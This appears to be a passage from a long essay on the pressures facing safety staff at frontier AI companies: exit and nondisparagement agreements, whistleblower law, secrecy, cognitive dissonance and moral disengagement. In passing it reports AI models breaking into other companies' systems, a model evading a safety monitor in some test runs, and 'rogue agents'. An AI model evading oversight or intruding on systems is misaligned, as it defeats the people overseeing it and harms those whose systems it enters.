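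The pauses in the summer of 2026 are harder to interpret. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic acted partly in response to growing concern, including the July letter. But their models had just broken into other companies' systems, which would have been a reason to pause even if nobody had signed the letter. Amodei's plan appeared four days after Coxon resigned, so the resignation may have influenced its timing or wording. It probably didn't change his mind about slowing down, because Anthropic had already called for a coordinated slowdown in June.

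In these cases, companies gave up a contract or a clause, or paused some work. None of them shows employees persuading a company to stop competing to build frontier AI. But the public cases are a poor sample. If an employee persuaded her manager to delay a release by three weeks, nobody outside the company would hear of it, and hardly anyone would hear of it if he refused.

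## Confidentiality and nondisparagement obligations

Outsiders hear little about disputes inside frontier AI companies partly because employees have agreed not to talk about them. Ruth signed a confidentiality agreement on her first day, and her company may ask her to sign a stricter agreement when she leaves. These terms limit what she can say in public about a release she thinks was wrong, and whom she can ask for advice while she is still making up her mind.

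### Four kinds of restraint

Suppose Ruth has left the company and is giving a talk. She can't tell the audience that a model evaded her monitor in one run out of fifty, because she learned that at work and promised to keep such things confidential. She could still use the company's published documents to argue that it releases models too fast, unless she has also signed a nondisparagement clause, which forbids even true criticism based only on public information. Another term may forbid her to reveal that the clause exists, even if someone asks why she says so little about her old employer.

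What she noticed most while working there was an expectation, not mentioned in any contract, that staff would keep their opinions off the internet. Nobody told her this, but colleagues who posted their opinions seemed to get fewer invitations to important meetings.

Nondisparagement clauses may not be the main obstacle to criticism from former staff, though much of the public argument has been about them. In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a former OpenAI employee who later joined METR, which tests AI models, names three bigger obstacles. The first is ordinary confidentiality, which already covers anything a person saw inside the company. The second is the company's informal power to lose interest in joint research, enforce its confidentiality rules more strictly against a critic, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. The third is that many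 researchers want to be seen as neutral experts rather than campaigners. If the commenter is right, former staff might still rarely criticize a company in public even if it removed every nondisparagement clause.

### What secrecy protects

Companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. A thief who copied a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) could remove its trained refusals. A detailed report on how a model helped plan a biological weapon might help someone else plan one. Even someone who hates the race between companies has a reason to want training methods kept secret, since a leaked method helps every competitor catch up.

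None of this justifies hiding a fact because it is embarrassing. Ruth could say that her monitor failed a test without explaining how the model got past it. That would give an attacker very little, but it would let people ask why the company released the model.

Sometimes a warning to the public would reveal a trade secret. If an employee knows of a training method that will bring the next model in three months instead of a year, the public has good reason to want to know, but announcing it would also tell competitors that such a method exists. In an online discussion started by simeon_c, one participant made a similar point about researchers whose surprising views on AI timelines depend on trade secrets they can't discuss. A regulator bound to secrecy could hear the details without passing them to competitors.

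### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize it. In the passage Willison quotes, she wrote that the promise lasted for life and that merely acknowledging the agreement would break it. Five days later she published many of the documents.

OpenAI's main exit agreement was a general release, in which departing employees gave up legal claims against the company. It also forbade them to make disparaging remarks to any third party, required them to keep its terms confidential "now and forever", and made anyone who broke it liable for whatever damages OpenAI might suffer. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* points out that this liability had no upper limit, so a critical blog post could in principle have bankrupted its author.

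Companies that want such promises often offer extra severance pay in return. OpenAI instead used equity that its employees had already earned. Its separation letter told departing employees with vested equity that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep it. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer when millions of dollars might be at stake.

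One former employee got a lawyer and refused to sign. OpenAI then sent him papers that instead threatened to exclude him from future tender offers, the occasional sales at which people can turn shares in a private company into cash. He would have kept his equity but might have waited years for another way to sell it.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimates that more than 500 people may have signed a non-disparagement clause. Its list of former staff includes some who had moved to government AI safety institutes or to groups that evaluate models, though several said they had never signed or had since been released. One commenter doubted that the clause mattered much to such people, who already have to look impartial. That may be right, but the public had no way of knowing why they were silent, or whether they thought OpenAI was careful or reckless.

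Sam Altman apologized the day after the first article. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the provision but should have. The documents showed his signature on incorporation papers from April 2023 that gave the company broad powers over former employees' equity. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* says the documents suggest that he did know. His signature shows that he approved the papers, but not that he read every clause. Fortune (2025) reports that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew of the company's practices. Markov works for a competitor, but he made the allegation in a formal court declaration.

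On 23 May OpenAI reversed course. According to NBC Los Angeles, the company told former employees in a memo that it had not canceled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to remove nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release people from existing ones, except where both sides had promised not to disparage each other. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the release covered a majority of past employees.

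The memo left some people unsure which obligations still applied. The commenter from METR noted that the original agreement could change only in writing signed by both sides, so an email from OpenAI might not be enough to change it. Another former employee got an email that released him from nondisparagement but didn't mention the ban on revealing the agreement. He didn't discuss his release until the company gave him permission.

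### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and left two years later without signing the release. TIME puts the equity he risked at about $2 million. In the discussion that simeon_c started, he wrote that the equity would probably have been at least 85 percent of his family's net worth, and that they were doing fine. The confidentiality terms he had signed when he joined still applied, so he was risking the money only to keep his freedom to criticize the company. He said he wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say.

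People in the discussion asked whether he could have done more good by signing and giving the money away. Two million dollars would pay several safety researchers for a few years. One reply was that someone who has promised not to criticize a major AI company shouldn't lead work on AI safety or policy, so signing would have ruled out much of the useful work he could do. His refusal also helped expose the agreements, and that exposure ended the clause for most of the others, though nobody could have relied on this when he made his choice.

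If OpenAI has kept its word since the memo, he never lost the equity. But he had good reason to expect to lose it, so his refusal is as strong a sign of conviction as if he had. People who signed weren't necessarily greedy or cowardly. Someone with a week to decide and a family to support might reasonably assume the papers were standard, and some signers apparently didn't think the clause covered fair criticism.

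Kokotajlo soon spoke publicly about OpenAI. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff were "recklessly racing to be the first" to build artificial general intelligence. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports his estimate that nearly half the staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months.

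When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026, he had no vested equity that the company could threaten. He had been there for four months, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that equity vests only after six. He did give up what he would have earned by staying, and his warnings about the industry could lower the value of the equity he still holds in OpenAI.

### Anthropic's agreements

In the summer of 2024 a co-founder of Anthropic acknowledged that the company had also used nondisparagement terms. They had been standard in its severance agreements and appeared in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, had been removing them since 1 June, and now thought that their routine use conflicted with its mission. He added that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so, and that the company would not enforce the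 terms against anyone who raised safety concerns.

Neel Nanda had signed such an agreement when he left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months. He received cash for signing and had no equity to lose. Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer to advise him. Each side promised not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other and to keep the agreement's existence confidential. Nanda later thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak and hadn't seriously considered refusing to sign.

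Anthropic released him from both promises after he asked. He then wrote that he was broadly a fan of the company and that his biggest concern was its willingness to push the capabilities frontier and worsen the race. Readers can give his praise more weight because they know he was free to withhold it.

The co-founder also regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them, but Nanda's plainly forbade him to mention it. Anthropic's terms were still much less coercive than OpenAI's, because a person who refused them lost only an extra payment. The effect on outsiders was similar, though, because they couldn't tell who had signed.

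### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind, signed by name while apparently still bound by his concealed agreement with Anthropic.

The letter argues that companies know a great deal about the risks of their models and have only weak duties to share it. Employees are among the few people who could hold them to account, but ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects reports of illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were legal. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

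1. The company won't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or punish critics through their vested equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organization.
3. It will support open criticism, including in public, as long as people protect trade secrets.
4. It won't retaliate against someone who publicly shares confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

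The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee could decide for herself that the process had failed, misunderstand a test result, and publish something that helps an attacker. The signatories partly anticipate this by accepting that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate internal and official process exists, should use it first. But they don't say who decides whether a process is adequate. A company will tend to think its hotline is adequate, and an employee whose warning it rejected will tend to disagree. The independent organization in the second principle could settle some of these disputes if it had the right experts.

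### Legal protection in December 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some safety staff protection that didn't exist when the letter came out. The European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. British law also matters, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | Whom they can tell |
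| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or power to deal with the problem |
| EU whistleblower rules | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants, among others | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or an official body, and the public in limited cases |
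| British employment law | Workers | Breaches of the law, or a likely danger to anyone's health or safety | The employer or certain regulators, and others under stricter conditions |

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and it arises in one of a few listed ways, such as a model escaping its developer's control. Ruth tests models for hacking ability, so the act probably covers her. If she reasonably believed that a release posed such a danger, she could tell the attorney general even if the release was legal. The company could not lawfully fire her for it or use her contract to stop her. But the attorney general might have no power to delay a legal release, and the act doesn't protect her if she goes to a newspaper. The act therefore may or may not have protected the researchers whom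 OpenAI reportedly fired for sharing information about rogue agents, depending on their jobs and whom they told.

The act doesn't cover other people or other concerns. It probably wouldn't have covered Coxon, because he worked on pretraining. A lawful military contract like Google's isn't reportable just because an employee finds it appalling. A broken promise to a recruit isn't reportable either, unless the promise was also in the safety framework that the largest developers must publish and follow.

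In the EU, an employee is protected only if she can connect her concern to a breach of law. The AI Act makes this easier because it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a reckless release might violate that duty. She can also go public and remain protected if official reports have not led to appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. British law protects warnings about danger even when nobody has broken a law, so a London researcher may be able to report an alarming but legal decision. Nanda's agreement with Anthropic expressly preserved this right.

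The United States has no general equivalent. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI, whether or not they worked on safety. It would also stop employers from having them waive that protection. Since Anthropic's stock market listing, federal law has also protected its employees if they report what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders. A researcher could use this law if the company misled investors about a danger, but not if the company disclosed the danger and carried on.

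SB 53 also requires the largest developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on the company's response to a report. Separately, OpenAI has published a policy on raising concerns, and Google has a helpline for breaches of its code of conduct. According to AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, Anthropic's published policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy and leaves other misconduct to separate policies. The usefulness of such a channel depends on the policy behind it, so when Anthropic narrowed its pledge to pause, some decisions that an employee could once have reported as breaches became permitted.

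The commenter from METR supports a proposal that might help with such pledges. A company would mark certain public statements, and its employees could anonymously add caveats or contradictions for everyone to see. A promise to pause would be a good statement to mark, since outsiders could see whether the staff believed it.

### How secrecy adds to moral strain

Psychologists have mostly studied personal secrets. In *The Experience of Secrecy* (2017), Michael Slepian, Jinseok Chun and Malia Mason report ten studies covering more than 13,000 secrets, such as affairs, lies and hidden debts. People thought about their secrets on their own far more often than they had to hide them in conversation. Those who thought about their secrets more often also reported lower well-being, but how often they had to hide them had little relation to well-being.

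The studies, some of which followed people over time, can't rule out that unhappy people brood more about everything, including their secrets. Ruth's situation also differs from hiding an affair, because she didn't choose secrecy out of shame and her whole team knows about the confidential test result. If the finding applies to her at all, the strain probably comes less from dodging questions than from dwelling on a problem she can't discuss with anyone outside the company.

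In later research with about 800 participants, Slepian and Edythe Moulton-Tetlock found that people who had confided a secret felt better able to cope with it, and that feeling better able to cope was associated with higher well-being. Ruth can confide in her teammates, but they have the same employer and much the same financial interest as she does. She may be able to tell a therapist how she feels, but a therapist can't judge whether her test was sound.

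A statistician friend might be able to help Ruth interpret her test of the monitor. If she ran it only fifty times and the monitor failed once, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1 percent to about 10 percent. He might tell her to run it another thousand times before deciding that her company had done something terrible, or point out that 10 percent would be much worse than she had feared. Without his advice, she could accept a real danger or spend months blaming herself for one that doesn't exist.

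Secrecy also weakens her plan to have a friend hold her to the conditions she wrote down for leaving. He won't know that two releases have gone ahead over her team's objections unless she tells him, and she may not be allowed to. Someone at another company could be having the same dispute, but if neither can mention it, each may conclude that her standards are unusual. If they could talk, they might agree that both companies were going too fast.

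A confidentiality agreement could isolate even someone who wants to talk, and in Litz's model isolation helps shame persist. Nobody seems to have tested this among safety staff.

### Carlsmith's agreement on public writing

Before he joined Anthropic, Joe Carlsmith spent some time settling what he would be allowed to write. He needs the company's approval for public writing specifically about his work there, such as on Claude's constitution. He can write about anything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also keeps the communications staff informally updated about any AI writing he plans.

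The agreement allows him to say that Anthropic could help cause human extinction, and he said so in the same essay that described these terms. But it lets the company veto what he writes about the work he knows best as an insider. That is a real loss for readers, though most employers would want at least as much control.

Even with these terms, Carlsmith expects some informal pressure. He also thinks people will read his opinions on AI differently once he works for an AI company, which may discourage him from giving them. He will also be busy. He says that if he can't do roughly the public writing he wants to, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

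Few recruits have his bargaining power, since he was already a well-known writer with another good job. A newly graduated researcher could still ask to see the exit papers before accepting an offer, while the company is still trying to hire her.

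## Self-justification among staff who stay

Contracts may stop safety staff from criticizing their company to outsiders, but some critics worry more that staff will stop disagreeing with the company after a few years there. An employee who believes the company is doing wrong can end the conflict by resigning or by getting the company to change, but both are hard. It is easier to come to believe that the company is right, and to the employee that could feel the same as learning something.

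### Festinger's theory and the one-dollar lie

In 1957 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that when people's beliefs and actions conflict, they feel discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, and try to get rid of it. Someone who has publicly said something he doesn't believe can't unsay it, so he may change the belief instead.

A good excuse should reduce the discomfort. Festinger thought the amount of discomfort depended on D / (D + C), where D is the total weight of the thoughts that clash with what the person did and C is the total weight of those that fit with it, such as "they paid me a lot". Suppose a man is bribed to lie and, using invented weights, D is 6. If the bribe is small and C is 2, the ratio is 6/8, or 0.75. A large bribe that raises C to 18 lowers the ratio to 6/24, or 0.25. He should therefore feel worse after taking the small bribe, and be more likely to end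 up believing his lie.

Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, tested this on male students at Stanford. (This was the psychologist James Merrill Carlsmith, not the philosopher Joe Carlsmith.) Each student spent half an hour loading spools onto a tray and emptying it, then another half hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then claimed that his usual helper hadn't come in, and offered the student either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun. The next participant was really an undergraduate working for the experimenters. A control group did the tasks but wasn't asked to lie. Afterwards an interviewer, who seemed to be running a separate survey and didn't know which group a student belonged to, asked for ratings from −5 to +5.

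| Group (20 students each) | Enjoyment of the tasks | Wish to join a similar experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No lie | −0.45 | −0.62 |
| Lied for $1 | +1.35 | +1.20 |
| Lied for $20 | −0.05 | −0.25 |

The $1 students rated the tasks as fairly enjoyable, while the $20 students rated them about the same as the control group did. (The differences in the last column were too uncertain to be strong evidence.) Raters who studied secret recordings of the conversations found the $20 students, if anything, slightly more convincing, which is evidence against the idea that the $1 students had talked themselves into it by arguing harder.

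Twenty students per group is a small sample. Festinger and Carlsmith also dropped eleven others from the analysis, including seven from the $1 group. Four of those seven had refused the money, told the woman the truth or insisted on calling her later to explain, while two in the $20 group had refused the money. These students were presumably the least likely to come to believe the lie, so excluding them may have exaggerated the effect.

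### The 2024 replication

Later researchers mostly varied how free people felt rather than how much they were paid, because someone who could easily have refused has less of an excuse. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated one such experiment with 4,898 recruits in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. In most of the laboratories, two groups of students wrote arguments for raising tuition at their own university. The experimenter told one group to write and reminded the other that they could refuse. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other policies for a committee to look into.

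The reminder made people feel freer (6.5 versus 4.4 on a nine-point scale) but did not change their opinions. The standardized difference in opinion between the first two groups was −0.03, compared with 2.40 in the original experiment, which had ten people per group.

Students who freely chose to argue for the policy did end up more favorable to it than those who wrote about something else, though the difference was small (0.26). They also felt more uncomfortable and conflicted, as Festinger would expect. But those who felt worst supported the policy least, which counts against the idea that people change their minds to relieve the discomfort. The students may just have persuaded themselves by spending five minutes thinking of arguments.

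Eddie Harmon-Jones, a psychologist who studies dissonance, defends the theory in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (QOSHE, 2026), a post written with Cindy Harmon-Jones. He says students in the low-choice group still felt moderately free, so it is no surprise that they changed their opinions too. He also asks why anyone would replicate an article in which only one of two experiments had worked. He cites two reanalyses of the replication's data that linked feeling free to a larger change of opinion. One of them, *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reports that only essay writers who said they had felt very free moved towards the position they had argued for.

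The complaint about the low-choice group's rating of 4.4 is fair. The reanalyses are weaker evidence, because nobody assigned feelings of choice at random. A student who came to like the policy might remember having written about it freely. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, 2024), the replication team's reply, discusses both the problem with perceived choice and various explanations that critics proposed afterwards. Harmon-Jones thinks the reply dismissed the criticisms. His most surprising evidence is an experiment in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, shifted its stated attitudes after writing an essay, and shifted them more when it had a choice. He suggests that this may be the best proof that people do the same. The result seems more likely to reflect the model's training on a great deal of human writing, some of it about dissonance.

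### The flood that didn't come

The theory's most famous story is less well supported. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described joining the followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who expected a great flood on 21 December 1954 and rescue by flying saucers. They reported that when neither came, the believers became more convinced and started looking for converts.

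Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, drew on newly unsealed archives to argue that the book's account is false and that the three psychologists who wrote it knew this. According to Kelly, the group had been seeking converts well before the date, Martin recanted afterwards, and her followers soon dispersed. Riecken, one of the psychologists, posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climax of the story. Kelly also lists later studies of failed prophecies, in which believers mostly lost conviction or recruited less.

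Harmon-Jones answers that Festinger set five conditions for beliefs to grow stronger and never said that this would always happen or last. He also cites a 1975 experiment in which Christians who believed an article denying that Jesus was the son of God later expressed stronger faith. The experiment supports the theory but doesn't defend the book against Kelly's charge that Festinger and his colleagues misreported what they saw. One commenter on *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* pointed out that if Kelly is right, Festinger and his colleagues are a better example of dissonance than the cult was, because they met evidence against their prediction and then tried to win converts for it.

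Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education program at the University of Texas, argues that a flawed founding study doesn't refute a theory, just as the faults in Stanley Milgram's experiments don't show that people never obey authority. That is right, but the theory must then rest on later experiments, and the largest one supports only part of it. The best test here would involve commitments that require sacrifice. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* looks for such evidence in studies of military conscription and fraternity hazing.

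People who argue for a position they don't hold seem to move a little towards it, and they feel some conflict while doing so. Nobody has settled whether the conflict causes the movement or whether free choice matters. For AI companies, the best-supported prediction is therefore that staff who write company arguments they don't believe will move a little towards believing them. A policy employee who spends three years drafting the case for staying at the frontier argues for far longer than a student who spends five minutes on a question about tuition in an experiment, but whether the effect adds up over that time is a guess.

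### Four ways to change one's mind

Suppose that in January Ruth thinks it is reckless to release a model that can evade her monitor, but by October she thinks it is acceptable.

She might have reduced dissonance. In the spring she helped prepare such a release, and since she can't undo that, she decides it was fine. Or she might have engaged in motivated reasoning, reaching a conclusion partly because she wants it to be true. This can happen even if she has done nothing she regrets. She likes her colleagues and wants her shares to be worth something, so she accepts a reassuring test at once but searches an alarming one for mistakes. Or she might have morally disengaged, keeping her standards but no longer applying them to herself. She still thinks reckless releases are wrong, but she sees this one as the executive's decision. Finally, she might have new evidence, having run the test another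 thousand times and found that the monitor failed only twice.

Only the last is an honest change of mind, though more than one can happen at once. Motivated reasoning is especially hard to notice because it uses real arguments. In 2006 the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge asked people to judge arguments about gun control and affirmative action as fairly as they could. People with strong views spent longer on the arguments they disliked, mostly thinking up objections. A 2009 review by William Hart and colleagues found that people's odds of choosing to read something they agreed with were nearly twice their odds of choosing something they didn't. Intelligence and expertise don't seem to protect people much, perhaps because an expert can think of better objections.

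Ruth could ask herself what she would have done if a hundred of the thousand runs had failed. If she would have gone back to her manager to demand a delay, the test probably changed her mind, but if she would have decided that the test was unrealistic, she had already made up her mind.

### Bandura's eight mechanisms

The psychologist Albert Bandura listed eight ways people avoid blaming themselves for harmful conduct. The table matches each to an argument someone at an AI company might make. The arguments about rivals and competition are often made in public, and the wording of the others is invented.

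| Mechanism | Argument | Evidence that it is sound | Evidence that it is an excuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moral justification: the harm serves a good cause | "We have to be at the front to make AI safe" | The company has used its lead for something expensive, such as a long delay | Good and bad news about safety both become reasons to go faster |
| Euphemistic labeling: mild words hide the harm | "The model showed unexpected behavior" | The incident report also says that it broke into another company | Managers correct people who say "broke in" |
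| Advantageous comparison: something worse makes this look good | "Someone worse would build it" | Outside testers find real differences, and a worse company could in fact take over | The company lowers its standards whenever its rivals do |
| Displacement of responsibility: someone else forced or ordered it | "Competition leaves us no choice" | The company has sought binding limits on everyone, itself included | It opposes limits that would bind its rivals equally |
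| Diffusion of responsibility: each person does only a small part | "I only work on safety" | Her findings have changed releases, or researchers elsewhere use them | Her work mostly helps to sell the product, and she avoids asking about it |
| Minimizing the consequences | "Nobody has been badly hurt" | She keeps running tests that could find serious harm | She stopped looking after the first good result |
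| Dehumanization: the victims count for less | "The public wouldn't understand" | A particular detail really is too technical to explain, and she explains the rest | She uses this as a reason not to tell people that they are at risk |
| Attribution of blame: the victim or someone else brought it on | "The user broke our rules" | The company had no reasonable way to foresee the misuse | It knew of the weakness and released the model anyway |

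Of Bandura's mechanisms of moral disengagement, dehumanization fits safety staff least well. Bandura had in mind people who treat their victims as animals or savages, and safety staff rarely talk about the public that way. The closest parallel may be thinking of eight billion people only as a number in a calculation.

Matching an argument to the list also doesn't show that the argument is false. A surgeon who says that cutting a patient open serves a good cause is using moral justification, and she is right. Bandura's theory starts from conduct that is harmful by the person's own standards, but people disagree about whether building frontier AI is harmful. Questionnaire studies find that people who agree with such excuses in general also behave worse at work, but Ruth can't tell from this whether her own argument is an excuse.

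An employee can check how she uses the argument that "someone worse would build it", whether or not the argument is sound. She could write down what a rival would have to do for her to consider it careful enough. If the rival does those things and she then finds another reason why her company has to win, she was never relying on the comparison. She could also imagine hearing the argument from an engineer at the company she trusts least, who probably makes it too and believes it.

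A staff member's claim that "I only work on safety" is harder to check. One test is whether her team has ever delayed a release. Some critics expect that it hasn't, because they think companies fund safety research only while it is cheap and never slows anything down. One defender of working at these companies accepts much of that description but thinks the arrangement is a good one. Capabilities teams hate losing time but hardly miss 5 percent of their chips, which is enough for a lot of safety research. If that is why she stays, a lack of delays doesn't count against her. But she should then be able to name research that made some model safer and that her company didn't need mainly for its product.

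### Elmore's warning

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argues that nobody should work for the frontier AI companies, partly because the job will change people who take it. On this view, a recruit arrives meaning to argue for caution, then gets used to the salary and prestige and comes to admire her colleagues. Her old objections seem a little less pressing each year, and she never notices a moment when she gave in.

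One reader, who took no position on the conclusion, thought the argument depends on two claims, that people in general underestimate how much money, power and prestige will affect their judgment, and that they overestimate how much they will influence others compared with how much others will influence them. Arithmetic gives the second claim some support. If influence flows only between the members of a group, the total given must equal the total received, so they can't all give more than they receive. A few people can, such as a chief scientist or an unusually persuasive researcher, but a new employee among several thousand shouldn't assume that she is one of them.

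Dissonance theory supports Elmore less than one might expect. In the 1959 experiment, the students who were paid the most changed their minds least, because the money explained what they had done. A researcher who admits that she stays for the shares should therefore feel little need to believe that her company is good, while one who insists that she would never stay for the money needs another explanation for staying. If high pay does change beliefs, motivated reasoning better explains how. A researcher's shares are worth more if the company succeeds, so she has a reason to hope that its success is good for the world.

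Some public evidence seems to count against Elmore. Evan Hubinger and Joe Carlsmith both work at Anthropic, and neither has talked himself out of believing in the danger, at least in public. But Elmore could answer that a person can stay afraid and still change her mind about what should be done. She can go from "this could kill everyone, so nobody should build it" to "this could kill everyone, so we had better build it first" without changing her estimate of the risk.

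The defender of the 5 percent bargain also argues, more simply, that a person can work for a company and disagree with it, without finding a clever reason why each decision was secretly wise. He thinks anyone who can't do this, or who is easily swayed by social pressure, shouldn't take the job. This is good advice, but it requires people to judge their own resistance to influence, and Elmore argues that they judge it badly.

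Even if the job does change someone's beliefs, the new beliefs may be true. An employee who thinks her company is careful has an interest in thinking so, which is a reason to check her claim against the evidence. This is hard to do because much of the evidence is confidential and the rest concerns events that may never happen.

People who leave also have something to protect. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers even though he thought refusing would cost him most of his family's wealth. Anyone who gives up that much would find it painful to conclude later that the company had been fairly careful all along. In a 1959 experiment by Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills, women who went through an embarrassing initiation to join a discussion group liked the group better than those who got in easily, although the discussion was deliberately dull. Some outside critics have built careers,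 friendships and a reputation for foresight on the belief that these companies are reckless, though they haven't necessarily sacrificed anything.

Some people's opinions should be discounted for self-interest more than others'. Millions of dollars in unsold shares are a larger stake than a salary at a campaign group. A critic who changes his mind about AI companies could also probably get a job at one, but a researcher who concludes that she has spent five years making the world more dangerous has no comparable prospect.

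### Carlsmith's precautions

Before joining Anthropic, Joe Carlsmith took several precautions against this kind of change. He had already published many of his main views on AI, so he and his readers can compare them with what he says later. He planned to stay in contact with people with a variety of views. He also planned to keep his spending and financial commitments low enough that he would be comfortable if he left, or if Anthropic's equity or the AI industry as a whole lost value. He acknowledged that some risk from financial incentives would remain, and that he already owned shares in public companies that do well when AI does.

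He refused to promise that he would never move closer to his colleagues' views, because he saw no strong enough reason to distrust his future conclusions. This is reasonable, since a person who has sworn not to be persuaded can't learn from working there. Without that promise, though, the published record can show that his views changed but not whether the change was honest.

His condition about public writing has a similar gap, because it depends on how much he wants to write. After two years at the company, his priorities may have changed and he may want to write less. Under this condition, he would then have no reason to leave, however little he had written. A fixed number, such as four essays a year on subjects outside his job, would be cruder but harder to satisfy by accident.

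In classic dissonance theory, a researcher with enough savings to resign easily is staying by choice, so she should feel more pressure to believe that staying is right. The 2024 replication gives some reason to doubt this, because having more choice didn't change what people believed. In any case, savings let her leave once she has concluded that she should, while someone whose mortgage depends on unvested shares has a strong reason to avoid that conclusion.

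### An exit condition that slips

Ruth's note from January says: "I will resign if the company releases two more models this year over my team's objections."

In March the company releases a model that Ruth's team had said in writing should wait, and she counts this as the first time the team has been overruled. In July the team asks for three more weeks, but the executive gives them four days and adds a filter. The team changes "we object" in its draft memo to "remaining concerns" in the final version. Ruth decides that concerns aren't objections, so she doesn't count this one. In October the company releases a smaller model without consulting the team, so there is no objection on record to overrule. On 31 December her count is still one, and she is pleased to have kept her word.

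Each step had some merit. The filter did help, and the smaller model probably was less dangerous. But if someone had described to her in January what happened in July and asked whether it would count, she would almost certainly have said yes.

A better note would settle these cases beforehand. Under it, a release would count if most of the team thought a week earlier that it should wait, whatever the final memo said, or if nobody asked the team. Someone else would decide unclear cases, perhaps a colleague on another team, since a friend outside the company may not be allowed to hear the details. That colleague would also have shares, though. Or Ruth could add a condition that outsiders can check, such as the company weakening its published safety policy for a second time.

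She also needs to be able to change the note, because she might have been wrong in January. Suppose the company releases a model over her team's objections because it can repair a flaw that criminals are using to shut down hospitals. She may well think this release shouldn't count as a reason to resign. She could let any change apply only to releases at least three months away. Anything she has really learned will still be true by then, but she couldn't use the change to get out of resigning over the current release.

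Resigning is also such a severe penalty that she has a strong motive to decide the condition hasn't been met. She might do better with a smaller first step, such as telling her manager after one release that she is applying for other jobs. Some people suggest publicly announcing two sets of lines. If the company crossed the first, she would seriously reconsider staying, and if it crossed the second, she would be committed to leaving. A public promise is more embarrassing to break, but it also gives her more to defend if she later thinks it was a mistake.

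### Evidence for such safeguards

The evidence comes from other settings. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw tested ways to stop people from putting more money into a failing product they had chosen. Setting a minimum target beforehand, below which they would change course, was one method that helped. This supports writing conditions down early, though the participants were students with an imaginary budget who had nothing to lose by giving up.

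An outside reviewer's questions can also help. In a 1984 study, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston found that telling people to be fair and unbiased did little to reduce bias in how they judged evidence about the death penalty. It worked better to ask them whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Ruth's reviewer could ask her that about every test, and answering would take her only a few minutes.

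The best evidence about real commitments may come from smokers in the Philippines. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered some of them a savings account whose contents they would lose if they failed a urine test for nicotine six months later. Only about one in nine signed up, but smokers who got the offer were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass than those who didn't get it, and the difference was still there after a year. The test leaves much less room for interpretation than a memo about remaining concerns.

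## Pressure from colleagues and from outside critics

Ruth can write a note to guard against her own excuses, but other people also make demands on her, and she can't meet them all. The manager in charge of the next release wants her tests finished by Friday. The policy team wants a result it can show to a regulator. Her old friend from graduate school wants her to resign, and a protester outside the office wants the whole company to stop.

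### Role conflict

Role conflict occurs when a worker faces incompatible demands. Robert Kahn and colleagues described it in *Organizational Stress* (1964). The conflict can come from one person, such as a manager who wants a thorough test by Friday when it takes three weeks. It can also come from two people who want different things, or from a clash between the job and the worker's own values. Kahn and colleagues found more role conflict in jobs that involve dealing with outsiders, who don't share the organization's priorities.

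Later questionnaire studies link role conflict to tension, dissatisfaction and thoughts of leaving. Many surveyed people only once, though, so the unhappiness may have come before the role conflict.

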